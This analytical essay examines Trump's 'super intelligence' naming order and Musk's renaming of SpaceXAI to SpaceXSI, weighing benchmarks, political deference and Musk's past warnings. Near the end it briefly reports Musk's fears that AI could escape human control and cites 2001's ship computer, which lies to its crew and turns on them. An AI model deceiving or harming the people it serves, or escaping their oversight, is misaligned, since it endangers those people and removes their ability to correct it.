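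Much of Trump's case is an objection to the word "artificial." Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, sums up the UN announcement as a wish to drop the "A" in AI, and Frank mentions the complaint that "artificial" sounds fake. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. The second sense fits the field's name, which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in 1955 when they proposed a summer workshop on thinking machines. In that sense "artificial" is accurate for Grok, because engineers built it.

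A system can also be both artificial and super, and researchers often write "artificial superintelligence". "Artificial" describes where the intelligence came from, while "super" describes how good it is. So even if Trump is right that "super" fits, "artificial" may still be accurate.

Musk has added almost nothing to the argument. Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026) points out that he has not offered a technical definition of his own. It also reports the White House's explanation that the term is meant to recognize advances at the frontier of the technology and its potential benefits for Americans. The order's remark about how much today's frontier systems can do is closer to a real argument for the name.

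There is a better case for the name than the one Trump and Musk have made. "Artificial" describes how people made the thing, which was its remarkable feature when machines could do very little that looked intelligent. By 2026 almost everyone knows that a chatbot is a machine, but they may not know that it can beat specialists at a growing list of tasks. A good name would draw attention to that. People stopped calling cars "horseless carriages" for a similar reason, once the absence of a horse was no longer remarkable.

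This comparison is flawed because "super" implies a comparison, while "car" implies nothing about performance, so a slow car is still a car. Whether "super" fits depends on what the system is better than, at how many things, and by how much.

### What researchers mean by superintelligence

The day after Trump's speech, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that "super intelligence" already described hypothetical machines that outperform humans at a broad range of tasks.

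The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 article, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to far outperform the best person at every intellectual activity. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

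The definition most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is only slightly less strict than Good's "all". Bostrom gives Deep Fritz as an example of a program that doesn't qualify, because it plays chess better than people do but can do nothing else. His definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so in principle a superintelligence might not be artificial.

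Trump's usage has no such threshold, and the order only borrows the existing legal definition of AI. To judge whether "super" is accurate it helps to separate three standards, which differ in how much a system has to be better at:

- **Some tasks.** Computers met this standard decades ago. Pocket calculators do arithmetic better than accountants, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. If this is all that "super" means then the word is accurate, but it was also accurate in 1997, and recent progress is no reason to adopt it now.
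- **Most tasks.** A system that met this standard would be something new, and calling it "super" would be natural. The difficulty is in the counting. The answer depends on which tasks go on the list, and on whether a five-minute question counts as much as a month-long project.
- **Nearly all tasks.** This is close to Bostrom's definition, though still weaker, since he also requires the system to be better by a lot.

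Trump's argument is most interesting if he means that AI surpasses people at "most tasks". Nobody could have claimed that of any machine in 1997, and it doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, which is what Good had in mind.

### How the best systems of late 2026 measure up

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-style mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires it to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. According to OpenAI, the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

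The open problems are the best evidence for the name because experts had tried and failed to solve them, whereas benchmarks test whether a model can find answers that somebody already knows. It matters less that the model "helped", since mathematicians help each other too.

The ARC-AGI-3 result is weaker support for "super" than the score suggests. GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but an assessment in OpenAI's announcement describes this as effectively matching people on the benchmark. Matching people in an unfamiliar environment is impressive, though it falls short of greatly exceeding them.

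These results easily meet the "some tasks" standard. Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, one general-purpose model did the mathematics, the hacking and the exploring. This generality is the main change since the 1990s and the best reason to think that the old vocabulary has become inadequate.

It is much harder to say whether such a model beats experts at most tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, combines benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 uses nine benchmarks, including tests of coding, business software, document reading, physics and long office assignments. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 57, against a median of 44 for comparable models.

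The score of 57 ranks the model against other models, so it doesn't mean "better than people at 57% of tasks". Human experts might score 90 or 30 on the same tests, and the ranking would be the same. The score does show that testers can still write plenty of tasks that one of the strongest models fails.

Legal work is an example. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 6.7% on a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. These are not the newest models, and there is no lawyer's score for comparison. But if competent lawyers can do most of this work, AI systems at or near the frontier in September were far below expert level at it.

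The best models now plausibly beat most experts most of the time on precisely stated problems with checkable answers. The evidence is too patchy to say whether they do so in professional work generally. The public models with results here look clearly short of the "nearly all tasks" standard, even without Bostrom's requirement of a wide margin.

Critics have made two complaints about the name, and pointing out that some systems already meet the weaker standards answers neither. In an October 7 opinion column for TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, Eric Hal Schwartz accuses Washington of pretending that "a terminology change is a technological strategy". Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Schwartz's complaint is about policy, and a defender of the term can agree with him,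 because a perfectly accurate name could still be a poor substitute for a strategy.

Tech Times UK's argument was closer to the complaint that the label overstates what the technology can do. Defenders of the name can reply that GPT-6 Astra's mathematics shows "super" isn't empty hype. That's true, but a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still fall well short of what researchers call superintelligence. Writing "super intelligence" as two words doesn't solve this, because the two terms sound the same when spoken.

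### Where Grok stands

Musk applied the term to his own company, so the name's accuracy depends on Grok, not on OpenAI's models. SpaceX released its latest model, Grok 4.7, on September 21. On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he partly blamed the slow progress on a rewrite of the company's training software. SpaceX does not seem to have released Grok 4.8 by early December.

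Grok had been among the leaders not long before. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), from August 12, gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (62) and Claude Opus 5 (63). Grok 4.6 was also priced at least 60% lower per unit of text than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

By late November, Artificial Analysis, which still listed the unit as SpaceXAI, had given Grok 4.7 a score of 35. That was the highest of any Grok model, but 22 points below GPT-6 Astra's 57.

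Grok's score fell from 61 to 35 because Artificial Analysis moved to a harder set of tests, not because Grok got worse. On the new tests, Grok 4.6 dropped from 61 to 31, and its average cost per task rose from $0.84 to $4.68. Grok 4.7 scored four points higher, at 35. GPT-6 Astra's 57 almost certainly comes from the harder set too, since it would otherwise have scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model it replaced. The 22-point gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably about right, although small revisions to the tests could shift it a little. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to the current leader is probably larger.

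Grok isn't equally far behind at everything. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Grok 4.6 at 67% on a test of business workflows, only two points behind GPT-6 Astra. SpaceX's own figures for Grok 4.7 are mixed in a similar way:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Software engineering | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
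| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (rating) | Office work lasting hours | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal work lasting hours | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beats Fable 5.1 on three of the seven benchmarks and costs a fifth as much for input and less than an eighth as much for output. That is a good result for SpaceX, but the company chose the comparison and left out GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had tested 12 days earlier. CursorBench also comes from the maker of Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy.

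Grok 4.7's legal score was almost three times as high as Fable 5.1's but still under 20%, which shows that a model can be far ahead of others without being "super".

None of the seven rows has a human score, so SpaceX hasn't shown that Grok beats experts at any of this work. But Grok is clearly better than experts at something. At its highest setting, Grok 4.7 averages about 24 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, and some of those tasks represent hours of office work. When it gets one of those tasks right, it has done the job much faster than a person could.

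The name SpaceXSI is accurate if "super" means better than experts at some tasks. SpaceX has published nothing to show that Grok is better than experts at most tasks, and that claim is doubtful even for stronger models. Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence as being better than people at nearly everything. If the leading models don't meet that standard, Grok doesn't either, and the name is inaccurate by their definition.

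Trump says that the term "super intelligence" is accurate now, and Musk wrote that SpaceX "is" a super intelligence company. A defender could instead say that the name describes a goal, which would be a sensible reading if Trump and Musk had argued for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and nobody took the name to mean that it had already built superintelligence.

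The timing also doesn't fit the accuracy explanation very well. Musk put "AI" into the unit's name in July. If better performance had persuaded him that "AI" was out of date, August would have been a natural time to change it, because Grok was then level with OpenAI's best model. He changed it in October, after OpenAI had pulled ahead. OpenAI kept "AI" in its name, even though its stronger model gave it a better claim to "super".

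## The case that the rename was deference to Trump

Musk put "AI" into the unit's name in July and agreed to take it out five days after Trump's order. That reversal is hard to explain without Trump, and a few critics have called it flattery or submission. They may be right, since SpaceX needs government contracts and licenses, and Musk has already had one expensive public quarrel with Trump. But the evidence about his motive is circumstantial, and the critics cite nothing from inside SpaceX or the White House.

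### What the coverage alleged

Most news reports gave the order of events but no motive. The Reuters story, which the South African news site Daily Maverick also published, and Constantin's article both mention Trump's push for the term and Musk's plan to rename the unit, but neither explains how the two are connected.

Headline writers tended to go a little further. Euronews titled its report *Musk to follow Trump and rebrand SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI* (2026), and TechRadar said he was renaming the unit "to match" Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The order is more likely than the Force to have prompted the rename, because Musk posted before dawn on the Sunday that Trump announced the Force. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls Musk the "most visible convert" and reports that a follower asked whether he would take up Trump's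 suggestion. Other outlets reported that the question was about renaming the company SpaceXSI, so this version may make the exchange sound more political than it was.

Explicit accusations about the rename itself are few, and the substantial ones come from three writers.

Mike Pearl of the technology site Gizmodo published his article on the day of the announcement. The headline of Pearl (2026), *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on ‘Super Intelligence’*, is much harsher than the article. Pearl thinks that the executives who went to the White House lunch are "cornered, and probably a little embarrassed", and he mentions remarks suggesting that Trump believed they had agreed to use his term. But he writes that it is unclear how much Trump is pressing them in private, if at all, and that Musk is plainly fond of the word "superintelligence".

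*Elon Musk, Toady* (Heer, 2026), a short post on the blog Pixel Envy, compares the order to a house style guide for the federal government. Nick Heer argues that because nobody outside the government has to follow it, anyone who does is showing loyalty to Trump. He adds that Musk "is a toady so this is to be expected".

Heer is right that an optional gesture reveals more than a compulsory one, but how much it reveals depends on how likely the person was to make it anyway. If a cautious bank renamed a division five days after a presidential order, it would be hard to think of an innocent reason. Musk, however, renamed Twitter "X" in 2023 against the advice of nearly everyone who knew about brands, and he had already renamed this same unit three months before the latest change. He changes names easily, so this change is weaker evidence of loyalty than it would be from most executives.

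The technology columnist M.G. Siegler made the fullest version of the accusation a week later in *SIgh* (Siegler, 2026). He calls the term a "litmus test of fealty" and argues that technology executives have little choice but to adopt it, because Trump would otherwise punish their companies and therefore their shareholders. His example is Apple's Tim Cook, who had courted Trump for years but then declined to join him on one overseas trip. Trump was soon complaining in public about "a little problem with Tim Cook". Cook later gave Trump a golden gift in the Oval Office, on camera.

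Siegler treats Musk's "It's better" post as a show of support for Trump, made just before Trump gave him a national medal. I doubt the post had much to do with the medal. Trump honored several technology leaders at once, and such a ceremony takes planning, so he had probably chosen the recipients before October 4. The medal is better evidence that the two men were already on good terms.

Other critics accused the whole industry of deferring to Trump. Steven Levy, writing in *Wired* before Musk's announcement, described the White House lunch as a loyalty test that executives had humiliated themselves to pass. *Bend the Knee* (Strange, 2026) compares the lunch to Count Dracula gathering his fellow monsters and telling them to stop calling their business "horror". Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) is also about technology leaders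 in general.

Pearl quotes Levy as betting that the executives would do the minimum needed to avoid Trump's anger and wait for the next administration to drop the idea. Musk did much more than the minimum. Saying "SI" in interviews would have been enough to stay out of trouble, so fear alone doesn't explain the rename very well. He either wanted something more than safety or had reasons of his own.

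### What the timing shows

Musk's remarks to reporters on September 29 are the most direct evidence of deference. He spoke outside the West Wing, with Trump beside him, a few hours after the lunch where Trump introduced the new policy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* that Musk began by praising "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me".

Musk was apologizing for saying "AI" in front of Trump, who had just chosen "SI". That was deference, but only the kind a guest shows a host, and plenty of people who would never rename a company would have done the same. The slip is more informative than the apology because it shows that "AI" still came naturally to Musk that afternoon, so he had not been using "SI" for long.

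Musk gave a different impression on October 4, when, Pearl reports, he replied to his own "It's better" post with "It always was" and posted the cover of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Judging by the posts' ID numbers, that reply came about 27 minutes after the first post and 20 seconds before he agreed to the rename.

If Musk already preferred "SI", he could have used it in July, when he was choosing a new name for the unit and nobody was pressing him. He picked "SpaceXAI" instead, and neither he nor SpaceX seems to have complained about the "AI" in it until Trump did.

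This evidence is enough to conclude that the order prompted the rename. Without the order, the unit would almost certainly still have been called SpaceXAI in mid-October. There was no new model or change of ownership in those five days that could have prompted the rename instead.

The timing can't establish Musk's motive, because the dates would be the same whether he liked the term, found it funny or saw an easy way to please Trump. Distinguishing between these motives requires looking at what he stood to gain and how he has treated Trump before.

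### Musk and Trump since 2024

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. He spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in that year's elections, more than any other known donor.

On January 20, 2025, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Musk led in practice until the end of May. Musk kept his companies while he worked there, which created a conflict of interest. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, covers his 130 days in the administration, including federal contracts for his businesses and enforcement actions against them that ended. Warren is a Democrat and one of Musk's harshest critics, so her office was unlikely to give him the benefit of the doubt.

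Trump and Musk fell out within a week of Musk's departure. On June 3 Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Shares in his car company, Tesla, fell 14% that day. In July Musk announced a new political party, the America Party, but did not pursue it for long.

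Trump and Musk were speaking again by September 21, 2025, when they shook hands at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk. In November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince, and Trump renominated Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown on SpaceX's rockets, to run NASA. Trump had withdrawn the first nomination just before the quarrel. In January 2026 Musk posted about a "lovely dinner" with the president and first lady.

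Musk also has business ties to Trump's family. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the xAI purchase that the outside investors in Musk's companies included 1789 Capital, a fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. By the autumn of 2026, Musk had eaten lunch with the president, appeared beside him in front of reporters, and been included on his list of medal winners.

Musk's quarrel with Trump is evidence for both sides. Musk attacked the president over a spending bill while his companies' contracts were at risk, so he does not always defer. But he also learned that week how quickly Trump would threaten SpaceX, and since they reconciled he has had a working relationship to protect. Renaming one unit is a very easy way to help protect it.

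### What SpaceX has at stake in Washington

The government is one of SpaceX's oldest and most important customers. These are some of the larger awards, along with the two main ones for Grok:

| Work | Customer | Date of award | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 national security launches | Space Force | April 2025 | $5.9 billion |
| Astronaut flights to the space station | NASA | From 2014 | About $4.9 billion |
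| Starship moon landings | NASA | 2021 and 2022 | About $4 billion |
| Vehicle to bring down the space station | NASA | June 2024 | Up to $843 million |
| AI for defense, including Grok | Defense Department | July 2025 | Up to $200 million |
| Grok for federal agencies | General Services Administration | September 2025 | 42 cents per agency |

These are the values agencies announced at the time, and later contract changes may have raised or lowered them. The table also leaves out secret work. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building a network of spy satellites under a $1.8 billion contract signed in 2021.

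Grok's share of this is tiny. Its Defense Department contract has a $200 million ceiling, the same as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Even if SpaceX eventually received all of it, that would be less than 3% of what its AI segment took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. SpaceX also nearly gave Grok away for 18 months by charging agencies 42 cents. It presumably hoped that they would get used to Grok and pay more later, so goodwill matters more than the current sums suggest.

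The launch contracts are worth far more, but Trump would find them hard to cancel. After his threat in June 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. SpaceX has also become less dependent on this money. In June 2025, Musk said he expected $15.5 billion in revenue for the year, with about $1.1 billion coming from NASA. SpaceX now takes in nearly $15 billion in a quarter.

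The government's permission may matter more to SpaceX than its payments. SpaceX needs launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and in January 2026 it asked the FCC to let it put up to a million satellites in orbit as data centers. It also needs the administration's patience because it develops frontier models, and the White House has been tightening its demands on companies that do. Heer notes that the Federal Trade Commission had just begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and wonders whether those two companies would now "spontaneously" discover the new term.

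Musk had good reasons to want Trump's favor, but they don't establish that he renamed the unit to get it. He had the same reasons in July, when he could have pleased Trump in other ways, and he will have them for as long as SpaceX flies rockets. Because the incentive is always present, almost anything he does for Trump can look calculated. It is also unclear how much the name could have added to any favor he had already won through the lunch, the accord and his praise of the term.

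### The Gulf of America

Stanciuc grouped the order with Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake. The gulf is the better precedent because private companies had to decide how to respond, and not all of them made the same choice.

On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" within 30 days. The order bound only federal agencies.

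**Google** said a week later that it would change its maps once the government had updated its official database of place names, and described this as its normal practice. It made the change on February 10. Users in the United States saw "Gulf of America", users in Mexico saw "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else saw both. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected, and in May announced that her government had sued Google. Google got little visible protection in Washington in return. In March the Justice Department repeated its demand that a court make Google sell its Chrome browser.

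Apple changed its maps for American users a day after Google and fared no better. In May, Trump complained about Cook and threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad.

**The Associated Press** (AP) kept "Gulf of Mexico" and told its journalists to also mention Trump's new name, "Gulf of America". AP serves readers around the world, and the older name had been in use for more than 400 years. On February 11 the White House turned an AP reporter away from an Oval Office event over this, and it soon barred the agency from Air Force One as well. AP sued three officials. In April Trevor McFadden, a federal judge appointed by Trump, ruled that the White House could not exclude AP's journalists for their viewpoint while admitting others. In June an appeals court voted two to one to suspend most of his order, which let the White House keep choosing who could enter small spaces such as the Oval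 Office.

A technology executive could reasonably have concluded from all this that openly refusing hurts a company and that complying gains it very little. This supports a modest version of the deference argument, in which executives use Trump's word to avoid trouble. It gives less support to the idea that Musk expected a reward.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. AP had to write about the gulf every day, so it couldn't avoid taking a side, whereas SpaceX could have left its unit's name alone, as OpenAI did, and Trump might never have noticed. Google and Apple could also say they were following their usual database, but Heer notes that "super intelligence" has no equivalent database. Musk's choice was therefore more his own than theirs had been.

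### The "enemy" post

Trump made his clearest threat over the word on October 8, four days after Musk's announcement. He wrote on Truth Social that anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of his own "more accurate term" was, in the eyes of the White House, "THE ENEMY!"

*Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (De La Garza, 2026) reports that Trump offered no further explanation. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he didn't say what would happen to people or companies that kept the old term.

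Siegler uses the post to show the pressure executives faced. That is fair for decisions made afterward, but the post can't explain Musk's decision, which he had already announced on October 4. By then Trump had praised the new term and criticized the old one, but he had not yet called anyone an enemy for using the old term.

Trump's post could have affected how quickly SpaceX followed through. The unit's X account changed its name between October 5 and October 10, possibly after the post. The post could also have influenced the new segment name in the October 20 filing. By then, going back to "SpaceXAI" would have meant publicly abandoning Trump's word just after he had declared its opponents the enemy. Musk may have adopted the name on a whim and then found it awkward to drop.

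### Other explanations

Musk may have agreed with Trump on the merits. The events of July, noted above, weaken this explanation, but people do change their minds when someone suggests a word they hadn't considered. The Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said on Fox News that he liked SI because "'artificial' is not a very flattering thing". Bezos has his own interest in pleasing Trump, so he isn't neutral, but someone could honestly hold that opinion, including Musk.

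The rename may also have started as a joke. Musk named DOGE after an internet meme about a dog, and Tesla's model names were meant to spell "sexy". Siegler half-seriously suggests that Musk wanted to make a pun on "SXSI". Musk agreed to the change about 22 minutes after a stranger proposed it, and he was joking about "SI slopcore" the same day. A joke fits the record at least as well as a plan to win Trump's favor, but it doesn't explain as well why SpaceX then put the name in a formal filing, unless employees were just carrying out what Musk had said.

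Free publicity is a weaker explanation. The rename got attention, and Euronews alone ran the story in about a dozen languages. But much of the commentary was mocking, and Musk can get headlines without giving up a three-month-old brand.

Musk and Trump may have wanted the same thing. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) similarly argues that the name is meant to distract from the technology's problems. If they are right, Musk was helping a campaign that would benefit his own company rather than deferring to Trump.

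A wish to give the technology a cleaner image would explain why several executives took up the term at once. It fits Musk's own posts less well, because he paired the new term with "slop" on the day he announced the rename.

Musk probably had more than one reason for the rename, and pleasing Trump was plausibly among them. If SpaceX drops "SI" soon after Trump's term ends in January 2029, the critics' explanation will look somewhat stronger, though given Musk's record of renaming companies, the unit may already have a different name by then.

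## The case that the name contradicts Musk's warnings about superintelligence

"Super intelligence" is a strange brand for Musk to choose, because he spent a decade warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity. He argues that he can't stop other people from building it, so he should help build it well. That position is coherent, and he has held it since 2023, so the October rename did not reverse it. But his AI unit has a poor safety record for a company whose founder says he joined the race to improve the outcome.

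### The warnings, 2014 to 2024

Musk's public warnings began with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book whose cover he posted on the day of the rename. He recommended it on Twitter on August 2, 2014. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The next day he posted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes this second post as its starting point.

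That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Almost 12 years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) still presented the line as a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon* gives the less famous continuation, about the man in such stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "It doesn't work out," Musk said. The man represents a developer who trusts his own precautions, so the warning applies to Musk now as much as to anyone. Musk also asked for national and international oversight.

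Musk backed his warnings with money. In January 2015 he committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, for "research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". That December he helped found OpenAI, also as a nonprofit. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, attributes his OpenAI donations to his belief that AI was the "biggest existential threat" to humankind. He later testified that these donations came to $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

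On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted them to regulate it before a disaster rather than after one, as usually happens.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yet he had already incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on March 9, about two weeks before the date on the letter. A pause would have helped xAI, which had built nothing yet, catch up with its rivals. That doesn't prove he signed for that reason, since he had been saying much the same thing about AI for nine years.

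Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence that his warnings were sincere. The California bill would have made developers of the largest models, including xAI, take precautions against catastrophic harm. On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that the state "should probably pass" the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

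*Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024), a summary of Musk's March 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, gives his odds of catastrophe as 10% to 20%, a range he shared with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. That October he called AI "a significant existential threat", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported. The range is a guess rather than a calculation. Taken literally, it puts everyone alive at about the same risk as one round of Russian roulette.

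### From Grok 4 to the rename

Musk sounded more relaxed when he presented Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would like to be around to see it even if it turned out badly.

That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Musk does not seem to have signed it. His signature would have been major news, because he had helped fund the institute, signed its 2023 letter and by then owned a leading AI company.

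Musk returned to his old warnings in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He told the jury on April 28 that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026). He said he hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. He also spoke of "extreme concerns", according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk had a legal reason to sound worried, because his case depended on the claim that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to protect humanity.

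Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noticed the tension before the jury came in. She told Musk's lawyers that their client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She added that some people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

Musk's forecasts of when AI will overtake people have changed less than his tone. In the Diamandis interview, he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected it to exceed all of humanity combined by 2029 or 2030. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would surpass humanity as a whole around 2030, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. On the witness stand, he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as 2027, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, which was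 at least a year later than the date he had given Diamandis. In July, he said AI was about five years from exceeding humanity combined.

That July forecast comes from an interview with *The Economist*, his fullest recent discussion of the risk. Asked whether people would still be in control in ten years, he said, "I think it is unlikely" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). The interviewer reminded him of his 10% to 20% odds and asked whether he had changed his view. He said the risk was "not zero" but didn't repeat the range. When she asked again, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe.

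When Musk asked SpaceX employees in August to think of themselves as Grok's parents, he said that Grok would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs", according to Hong. He presented the training plan largely as a way to make Grok more capable, but the comparison also implies that a powerful AI will behave well if good people raise it. On September 14, less than three weeks before the rename, he warned about AI again. Semana's *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that he reminded people he had been doing so for years.

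### The charge of hypocrisy

Blurred Culture wrote that Musk warned against summoning a demon and "then he joined the race to summon it". That complaint is about founding xAI and would apply under any name, but the rename made the contradiction worse. A company called xAI could build useful software while its owner warned about superintelligence, because AI and superintelligence were different things. SpaceX has now named the unit after the danger he warned about.

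Musk could answer that SI is only the new federal word for AI, so he has named the company after chatbots, not the superintelligence he feared. The order's definition supports him, but his own posts don't do so consistently. He joked about "SI slopcore", but the book cover he posted the same day has the subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so he clearly knew the older meaning. Pearl points out that executives who like the word will have to explain whether they are just taking part in Trump's branding exercise or think today's models are superintelligent.

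By Musk's own forecasts, today's models are not superintelligent. In April he told the court that AI was only "getting close" to being as smart as any human. So if the name uses "superintelligence" in its older sense, it must describe a goal, and that reading conflicts most with his past warnings. If it uses the order's definition, the conflict is mostly a matter of taste.

Musk never promised not to build superintelligence, which weakens the charge that the name contradicts his warnings. He asked for care and oversight in 2014, regulation in 2017, and a six-month pause in 2023. People can reasonably work on a technology they think is dangerous, as many AI safety researchers do. But anyone who does so while giving odds of catastrophe like Musk's ought to have a good reason and be visibly more careful than competitors who worry less.

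### His reasons for building it anyway

The reasons Musk gave for launching xAI in July 2023 have hardly changed. He thought it "inevitable" that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as a human in all areas. He said he preferred to take part because spectators don't get to decide the outcome. He told an online audience that "the safest way to build an A.I." was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

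By 2026 Musk also sounded resigned. "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum," he told *The Economist*. He thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely result of continuing was "incredible abundance for all". His philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride." He gave similar reasons to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview recorded on August 6 and broadcast on October 20. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, Musk said he couldn't halt the industry and would rather try to influence its direction than watch from the side.

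Musk's claim that AI will arrive with or without him is plausible, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies would carry on if SpaceX closed its AI unit. But it doesn't follow that joining them reduces the danger, and the best counterexample is Musk's own history. He created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic later spun out of OpenAI. "These actions have actually resulted in knock-on effects that accelerated AI," he said in July, adding that he hadn't intended it. He concluded that he could be sad about it "or join the club".

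The same history could also support the opposite lesson, that founding another AI company to make AI safer tends to speed up the race. SpaceX is an active competitor in that race. Hong reports that it had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in August and was aiming for 10 by the end of 2027.

Musk's second reason is his hope that a truth-seeking AI, being curious about the universe, would find people interesting and prefer to see them flourish. According to the Diamandis summary, he also takes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a warning against training an AI to lie, because the ship's computer turns on its crew after its makers order it to conceal the truth.

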